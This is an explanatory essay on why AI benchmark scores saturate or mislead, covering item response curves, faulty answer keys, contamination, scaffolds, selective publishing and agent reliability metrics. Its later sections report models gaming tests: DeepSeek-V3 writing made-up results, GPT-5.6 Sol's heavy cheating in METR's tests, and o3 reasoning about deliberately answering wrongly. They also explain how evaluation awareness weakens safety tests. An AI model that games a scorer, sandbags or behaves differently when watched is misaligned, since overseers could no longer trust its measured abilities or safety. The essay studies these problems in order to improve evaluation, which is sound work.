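The scores of whole benchmarks don't show why a test loses its power. For that it helps to look at single questions. Psychometricians, who study tests for people, describe a question with an item response curve, which gives the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. A common version is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the person or model, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The curve is steep around that point and almost flat far above or below it.

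Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, and $a$ is 1. Their chances of success are 98.2% and 99.3% on a question with a difficulty of 0, and 38% and 62% on a question with a difficulty of 4.5. The expected gap between their scores reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, with about 30 of the harder questions or about 730 of the easier ones.

The amount a question contributes to an estimate of ability, called its information, is

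$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta))$$

When $a$ is 1, a question's information is 0.25 for a model with a 50% chance of success and about 0.01 for a model with a 99% chance. The information is zero if every model is certain to succeed or every model is certain to fail.

Easy questions also make real differences look small. Suppose two models get 70 and 50 of 100 hard questions right. If the test adds 900 questions that both get right, their scores become 97% and 95%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. A larger test therefore helps only if the new questions are hard enough for the best models to fail some of them. Akhtar and colleagues suggest harder questions and separate scores for different groups of questions, which would keep the easy questions from hiding differences on the harder ones.

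To estimate these curves, researchers need each model's result on each question, not just its total score. Stanford AIMS Lab has assembled these results for Humanity's Last Exam in a grid of 19 models and 1,792 questions. Only 39% of the cells have data, or about seven models per question. That is too few to estimate most of the curves well, but enough to identify questions that all the tested models pass or fail.

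### How fast recent tests filled up

Test designers have responded with harder tests, but top scores on these have quickly approached the maximum too. The original 2021 paper on MATH, the source of the MATH-500 questions, reported a best score of 6.9%. By 2025, the best score on MATH-500 was 99.2%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in late 2023 with a best score of 38.8%. By May 2026, it was "clearly saturated", according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Top scores on some newer tests have approached the maximum faster.

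| Test | Version | Early score | Later score | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50 problems at launch, 43 in the corrected set of June 2026 | about 5% (July 2025) | – | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private set | below 10% (March 2025) | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private set | 0.51% (March 2026) | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 100%, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) |
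| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions; newest score on 2,158 text-only questions | 8.0%, o1 | 25.3%, GPT-5 (2025) | 55.5%, Claude Fable 5 (2026) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported that Epoch AI had declared it saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The 93-point rise in scores is approximate, because the early and newest scores come from different sets of problems. The benchmark has only 43 problems, so each is worth more than 2 points, which makes it hard to tell two strong models apart even before they reach the maximum score.

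The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about eight months. In each of its games, a model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and must find out by trial what the actions do and how to win. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the verified record as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a different one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both kinds of scaffold, so some of the final rise may come from the scaffold.

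Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because its creators, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, chose questions that models got wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process. Contributors tried out questions on several leading models more than 70,000 times, and only the 13,000 or so questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers, who helped reduce them to 2,500. Some of the later improvement was therefore probably easy to get, since a new model doesn't fail on exactly the same questions as the old ones. The paper also warns that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress. Of the tests in the table, this one has the most room left for improvement, although Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7% with tools, above the 55.5% shown.

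Epoch AI thinks the usual design for reasoning tests is obsolete. These tests use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can finish within several hours and still do better than AI. Epoch AI argues that a new test has to give up at least one of these features. For example, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The top models scored around 40%. Other options are to have judges assess work that has no single right answer, as they already do for law review articles, or to set mathematics problems that nobody has solved.

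Some tasks have no natural ceiling. For example, one benchmark measures how well AI systems can train other models, and a better result is always possible. Tests like these should last longer, but they cost more to create, and tasks with no fixed right answer are often harder to grade. It is also hard to predict how long they will last. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered all of its proposed categories far from saturated and suggested that ARC-AGI arguably belonged to one of them, but ARC-AGI-3 had a perfect score six months later.

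### What if the models have mastered the task?

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral. They say that when the leading models all do well on a valid test of a clearly defined ability, it may mean that models can now reliably do the task. ARC-AGI-1 seems to be an example. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, about the same as the best models now. Someone who needs a system to solve puzzles of this kind would do about equally well with any of the five tied models.

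But a high score on a test can reflect a narrower skill than the test's name implies. Inkling 2 Small comes within a point or two of those human scores on ARC-AGI-1, but it gets only 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where every puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public.

When GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, OpenAI's president suggested that people might look back on the model as the start of artificial general intelligence. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize replied that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove this, because its closed, predictable games don't capture the complexity of the real world.

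When scores are close to 100%, the remaining errors also matter more than the scores suggest. On MATH-500, a model that scores 99.2% gets 4 questions wrong, while one that scores 98.2% gets 9 wrong. If that difference held up, the weaker model would make more than twice as many mistakes, which many users would care about, but the test is too small to show whether it would. Even a model with no errors on 500 questions could have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million runs, that could mean anywhere from no failures to about 6,000.

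The scoring rule can also hide differences between models. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed when they first saw the game. Zeng and colleagues explain that a model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. According to Live Science, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, but a model that only matched people on every level would also score 100%. Action counts could therefore still separate models with the same score, and ARC Prize wouldn't need new games to measure them.

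Mistaking saturation for mastery can also affect regulation. Akhtar and Reuel warn in their slides that fixed lists of benchmarks in official rules may go out of date faster than governments can revise them. They think the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known flaws, because officials may think a question about a model's abilities is settled when it isn't.

### Can a combined scale keep models apart?

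Another reply is that no one has to rely on a single test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a curve much like the one for single questions. It treats each benchmark $b$ as having a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and each model $m$ as having a capability $C_m$:

$$\text{score}(m, b) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared without having been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link them. If one model has results only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, the scores of models tested on both show how much harder the new ones are. When the best models score near the maximum on a benchmark, harder benchmarks can replace it on the same scale.

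So far this has worked. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while one benchmark after another reached its ceiling. This is good evidence that models can keep improving after tests saturate.

The combined scale still has the problem with easy questions, though. A benchmark on which all the leading models score 98% gives almost no information about their order, so their positions depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them. If the leading models all reach similarly high scores on those too, the scale can no longer separate them. A perfect score is especially unhelpful because the curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. GPT-6.2's result on ARC-AGI-3 can show that the model is above some level,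 but not how far above.

A combined score can also show that the best model beats the average without showing whether it beats its closest rival. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 for that model on the company's own combined index, compared with a median of 40 for similar models. But someone choosing between the top two models needs to know the gap between their scores and its margin of error.

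Placing every model on a single scale also assumes that they differ mainly in one general ability. The scale works as well as it does because strong models tend to be strong at many things. But the order of two closely matched models can depend on which tests the scale includes. For example, a combined index could favour either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on which of the coding benchmarks mentioned earlier it included.

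The points on such a scale also don't correspond to any particular task. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, but a law firm can't work out from this how many fewer indemnity clauses the newer model would misread.

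## When is a test score wrong or misleading?

A combined index is only as accurate as the scores in it, and a score can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the answers may have been in the model's training data. The score also depends on the software that runs the test and on which results the developer publishes. A model may also earn points without doing the task, or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

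### Wrong answer keys

τ²-bench is a test of customer-service agents. In one of its tasks, described in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a simulated customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining flights cost $402 and $306. The agent took all the right actions and answered $708. It failed the task anyway, because the key required the answer to contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer had just asked to cancel.

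Faulty questions like this put a false ceiling on honest scores. Suppose a share $b$ of the questions are faulty, and a model gets a share $p$ of the sound questions and a share $q$ of the faulty ones marked right. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-b)\,p + b\,q$$

If the answer key is wrong for 16% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 84%. A model that has memorised the key can score higher, and a weaker model that has memorised part of it can overtake a stronger one. For example, a model that gets 95% of the sound questions right and matches none of the key's wrong answers scores about 80%, while one that gets 90% of the sound questions right and matches 40% of the wrong answers scores 82%.

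Something close to this seems to have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before a human programmer fixed the bug or added the feature. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution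 that gave the function any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited problems, which were chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model could legitimately score at most 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so progress may have appeared to slow because scores were approaching that limit.

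OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

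If models passed only the sound tasks, they would score at most about 70%, but the best pass rate on the public tasks is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy. The engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Claude Opus 5's lead of 6.2 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark would be about 45 tasks on the public set, far fewer than the number of broken ones.

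The number of errors an audit finds depends heavily on how thorough it is. When Epoch AI had mathematicians re-check a random sample of its FrontierMath problems, they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. A single error can matter on a small test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a grader fault on one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems had lowered the scores of GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 by about two points each.

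The airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has 50 tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found errors in 24 of them, and tests agents only on the other 26. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 before they learned of the earlier work. In nine tasks the answer key conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average chance that an agent succeeds five times out of five (pass^5) from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models, which implies that the average on the faulty tasks was only about 1.6%.

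Part of that rise may come from how the team looked for errors. They began with tasks that agents almost never completed, or that stronger models failed relatively often, and removing hard tasks raises an average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The team did check the suspect tasks by hand, and two groups found many of the same problems, which is reassuring. But audits that start from failures are bad at finding wrong answers that the answer key accepts. The SWE-bench Verified audit also has this limitation, as does *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which re-examined 150 "fail" verdicts and attributed 23 (15.3%) to scoring errors or broken tasks. These percentages therefore don't measure a benchmark's whole error rate, which would include any mistaken passes, and those raise scores instead of lowering them.

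How a test is scored affects how often its verdicts are wrong. In the same study, WebArena, which compares an agent's answer with a stored one, failed acceptable work in 21.7% of the verdicts examined. The study found no errors in 24 verdicts from WorkArena, which checks whether the right records changed in the database, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 12%.

When a language model grades a test, its limitations can affect the results. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) graded five leading models on 4,181 cleaned-up mathematics problems with two different judges. Both the scores and the ranking depended on the judge. People checked a sample of the clean questions on which the judges disagreed, and found that the older judge had made an error in 96.4% of them. This check did not measure how often both judges were wrong on the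 same question.

### Answers seen in training

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Searching the data is the most direct way to detect it, but only the developer can do that, and no major developer adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests. Outsiders can instead try to get a model to reproduce the test, or compare its scores on exposed questions with its scores on questions that can't have been in its training data.

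OpenAI tried the first of these for its SWE-bench Verified audit. It gave GPT-5 all the details of each problem, including the human solution, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. A judge model graded how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away in its questions.

All three models had memorized some of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function it came from. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced details of the description and the solution. GPT-5.2, given part of a description, wrote the two lines that the human programmer had added, though in a slightly different place. The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest evidence, because the description nearly gives the solution away and a good programmer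 might write much the same lines. The quoted comment is stronger evidence, because its wording would be hard to guess.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's chain of thought included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version. The model could have learned this from the project's published release notes without seeing the benchmark. The effect on the score is the same either way, and the 31 problems are worth 6.2 points.

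The audit establishes that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores, because a model that can recite a solution when questioned may not have used it during the test. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they were trained on, but gives no figure. A model that can't recite a solution may still have been trained on the problem, and that training can help even if no one can extract the solution from the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete solution word for word.

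The second method gives a figure, but it is often very uncertain. FrontierMath suits this method because OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but a held-out set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones, which is the pattern contamination would produce. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively, the opposite pattern. Neither difference is statistically significant.

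This is some evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. OpenAI has solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which leaves only 53 for comparison, and the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 15 points either way. A held-out set needs to be fairly large to be much use. The comparison also can't show whether OpenAI trained on the problems, since it could have access to the solutions without training on them.

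An agent with access to the web can also find the answers during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer to its task in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, but continued the task without using it. Evaluators can block such sites, but they have to keep updating the blocklist.

### The setup of the test

Two evaluators running the same benchmark often use different prompts and settings. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each used its own prompt, and the default temperature ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied these settings for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that difference isn't statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the settings stayed the same. The Decoder's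 *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range without this qualification, making prompts sound more important than the experiment suggests.

Scaffolds matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. The best score on that benchmark had risen by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so switching the scaffold could change a score by about as much as a year of progress at that rate.

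GPT-6 Astra is a more extreme case. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a different one. Both scores may be correct. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to find out what a model can do. By that logic, the 62.7% should be used to compare Astra with other models run on the standard scaffold, and the 99.9% to show what Astra can do with more suitable software. It would be a mistake to compare one model's 99.9% with another's score on the standard scaffold and credit the whole difference to the model.

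For open-weight models, the company that hosts the model can affect the score even more than the scaffold does. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on several open models through various hosting companies. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best company and below 40% with two others. Some companies cut answers short, returned empty ones, or refused requests that came too fast. One ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. New models fared worst, though people most want results when a model is new.

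These figures overstate the problem for published scores. Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer because it wanted to measure how much trouble the hosts caused. For its own leaderboard, it normally tries to clear such errors before it reports a score, but it doesn't always succeed. When it tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts, and most of those would have counted as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, and it is unclear whether it would have solved some of the eight without the errors.

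A fixed limit on how much a model may write can become unfair as models change. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit on FrontierMath tenfold because newer models increasingly ran out. Scores from before and after the change come from somewhat different tests, even though the problems were the same.

### The best of several versions

Developers can publish only their flattering benchmark scores, and they have many benchmarks to choose from. In 2025, 11 prominent developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases. If a public leaderboard lets developers test several versions of a model privately and publish one score, they can also choose which version's score to publish.

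Suppose a developer submits versions that are all equally good, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The expected score of the best one is above their true level by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] - \mu = c_N \times 1.5$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With ten versions, the developer gains about 2.3 points from luck alone. A rival that submits one version gains nothing on average. Near the top of a leaderboard, that can decide the order.

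When a developer tries several versions on such a leaderboard and releases the best, the winner's higher score is partly luck, though also partly deserved if the versions really differ. The operator can remove the luck by discarding that score and measuring the released version again on new data. An operator could defend keeping the original score by replying that every developer may do the same, that there is little point in listing models nobody can use, and that releasing the best of several versions is ordinary product development. But large companies can afford to make more versions, which gives them an advantage. And ordinary product development justifies using the test to choose a version, but not publishing the score that the choice was based on.

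A score can still mislead after a retest, because a developer that tries many versions also learns what raises scores on the leaderboard, such as longer or friendlier answers, and can tune its model accordingly. The new score would then accurately measure success on that leaderboard but be less informative about anything else.

### Points without the work

Agents sometimes meet a scorer's conditions without doing the task. The Decoder describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The people who set up the test had left later versions of the code, including the solutions, where the model could read them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a run in which DeepSeek-V3 was supposed to reproduce a research result. After getting errors when it ran the program, the model wrote made-up numbers into a file.

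Evaluators can fix a loophole once they know about it, but they also have to decide how to count the attempts in which a model used one. That decision can matter more than everything else in the test. METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. R&D World gives the three results:

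| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures probably understates what the model can do, since it might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or more. With so little data on long tasks, reclassifying a handful of attempts can move the estimate by days.

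Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard scoring rule. Under the most generous rule, it would be far ahead of both. The Decoder reports that METR itself believes the model isn't far above the best existing ones. METR's post should be read with some caution because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it before publication, although they did approve a finding that is unflattering to the company.

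Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test is to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test may not exist. This answers the objection that exploiting a loophole is still a success and that finding one takes ability. Their argument seems right for someone who wants software written, but the cheating rate may be the most useful result of the evaluation for someone worried about what an agent might do to reach a goal.

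Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read the logs (the record of everything an agent saw and did) instead of relying on the final pass or fail. Logs often run to millions of tokens, so in practice another model has to read them, and it may make mistakes. The researchers think this is manageable, because spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task. But detection solves only part of the problem. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought and detected a great deal of cheating, but still couldn't turn the results into one reliable number.

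### When a model recognises the test

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way when nobody is testing it. This is less certain when the model recognises that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might then score too low by doing badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or score too high by behaving unusually well in a test of safety.

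Kirgis and colleagues list two cases from published work on OpenAI's o3. In one, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it would face a penalty for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer wrongly. In the other, it considered underperforming but answered honestly. A scorer that checks only final answers would treat the second case the same as one in which the model never considered underperforming.

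These cases show that a model can reason about a test and act on that reasoning, but not how often this happens. Measured rates depend a lot on the method researchers use. Ulurmak and Kurban say that any claim about evaluation awareness should state the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring procedure. Researchers can count how many chains of thought mention a test, but that count is probably too low, because models often leave out things that influenced them, as the experiments with planted hints showed. It may also include cases where the model mentions the test but would have done the same anyway. So researchers also compare how a model behaves when it has reason to think someone is monitoring it with how it behaves when it doesn't. Even then, they have to assume that the model believes the story they give it.

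Suppose a safety test has 1,000 cases and the model behaves well in all of them. If the cases represent normal use, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour is about 3 divided by the number of cases, or 0.3%. Now suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of the cases as tests, and would behave well in those whatever it does elsewhere. Only the rest carry information about normal use, so the limit becomes

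$$\frac{3}{(1-r) \times 1000}$$

If the model recognises 90% of the cases, the limit is 3%, ten times higher. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no limit. Adding more cases of the same kind helps only in the first situation. The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised cases resemble real use, which may be optimistic.

Detecting that it is being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and probably makes little difference in many tests of ability. A model that detects a mathematics test still has to solve the problem. The concern is greatest when the model could easily behave either way and the test is meant to show which way it would behave.

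### Which errors change the ranking?

An error that affects all models equally changes their scores but not their order. If every model has the same $q$ in the formula for faulty questions, those questions shift and compress the scores but leave the better model ahead. Roughly the same thing happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported higher scores across the board but similar rankings after the corrections. Errors that affect some models more than others can also change the order.

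| Source of error | Usual effect on scores | Can it change rankings? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys or tests that fail correct answers | Lowers them | Yes, if some models have memorised or can guess the expected answer |
| Tests that check too little | Raises them | Yes, if some models leave more work unfinished |
| Contamination | Raises them | Yes, because models have seen different data |
| Unsuitable scaffold or unreliable host | Lowers them | Yes, because models depend on these to different degrees |
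| Publishing the best of several versions | Raises them | Yes, in favour of developers that submit more versions |
| Exploiting the scorer | Raises them if it counts as success, may lower them if it counts as failure | Yes, because some models do it more |
| Recognising the test | Either | Yes, if some models react to it more |

Even simple errors in a test's answer key may change how methods rank. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) compared four ways of running the same model, GPT-4o, on τ-bench's airline tasks. On all the tasks, a method in which the model reviews its own work succeeded 44.8% of the time, and simply calling the airline's tools succeeded 42.4% of the time. When the tasks with wrong answer keys were removed, simple tool calling led by 55.3% to 51.7%. There were so few tasks that both gaps could be chance. A third method came first both times,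 but only by 0.4 points with the faulty tasks included and 1.8 points without them.

Today's agents run on different scaffolds, have seen different parts of the test in training, and differ in how often they exploit a scorer. A ranking of agents is trustworthy to the extent that evaluators have held those things constant or checked that they don't matter. People often take ImageNet as a reason to trust rankings more than scores, because models kept their order when researchers rebuilt its test set, but every model in that study only had to label pictures.

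## Why is a model that is usually right still unreliable?

Suppose two agents both score 80% on a benchmark of ten tasks, which has a sound answer key and no tasks that leaked into training data. One agent solves the same eight tasks on every attempt and never solves the other two. The other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Anyone who worked with both for a month would notice the difference in reliability, which means how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average.

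Evaluators can measure part of this by running each task several times. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves task $t$ with probability $p_t$, and its attempts are independent, then over $T$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(1-(1-p_t)^k\right), \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t^{\,k}$$

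Outcome consistency measures only whether an agent's attempts at a task agree with each other. The variance of one attempt is $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success is a coin toss. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$, so the average over all tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(2p_t-1)^2$$

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
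|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent is more useful when someone can easily recognise a good result. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run it five times and keep a version that passes. If the answers are short enough to compare, taking the majority of five attempts raises its accuracy to about 94%, at five times the cost. Repetition doesn't improve the steady agent's results, but it is easier to use when nobody checks each one, because people can easily avoid the tasks it fails, such as NIST's table questions. An airline can't pay the same refund several times and choose the best outcome, and the erratic agent may decide two identical claims differently.

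An agent that fails every task on every attempt still gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

### Small errors over long tasks

An agent that books a trip or fixes a bug takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the task needs all $n$ steps, the agent completes the task with probability $q^n$. For 100 steps at 99% each,

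$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete just over a third of these tasks. To complete 90% of them, it could make only about one error in every 950 steps.

This calculation assumes that every error is fatal, which is often too pessimistic. An agent that runs its own code sees many of its mistakes. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes about 90% of the tasks.

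The other assumption, independence, fails when one cause affects many steps. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs, gets every step wrong in those runs, and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes 99% of the tasks instead of 37%. The formula can also be too optimistic. If later steps are harder than early ones, perhaps because the agent has more text to keep track of, an error rate measured on short tasks will understate the risk on long ones.

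The assumption that errors are independent is especially doubtful when developers use one agent to check another. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate rates gives the wrong answer. It also cites evidence that in some hierarchies of agents, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more tasks.

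The length of task a model can handle shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it is estimated to complete half the time, but it also estimates an 80% horizon. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% one (32 minutes). These figures show that a model can have a much longer 50% horizon than another without having a longer 80% one. The margins of error were wide, and METR has since revised its task collection, so we can't tell from them which model was more reliable.

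METR fits a curve to each model's results that amounts to

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is then $h_{50}/4^{1/\beta}$. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, which is a fairly flat curve.

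If the model had the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual 80% horizon was less than a third of those 93 minutes, so something besides length must have made tasks fail. Some short tasks were probably hard for the model for other reasons, or were faulty. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure isn't reliable enough to take literally, because a few badly specified short tasks would be enough to produce it. But it does mean that a 50% horizon of several hours is no evidence that a model can work unsupervised for several minutes.

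### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long measured reliability separately from average performance. The US aviation regulator's target, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, applies the same approach to AI agents. The study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures four dimensions of reliability using twelve metrics. The team used these metrics to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

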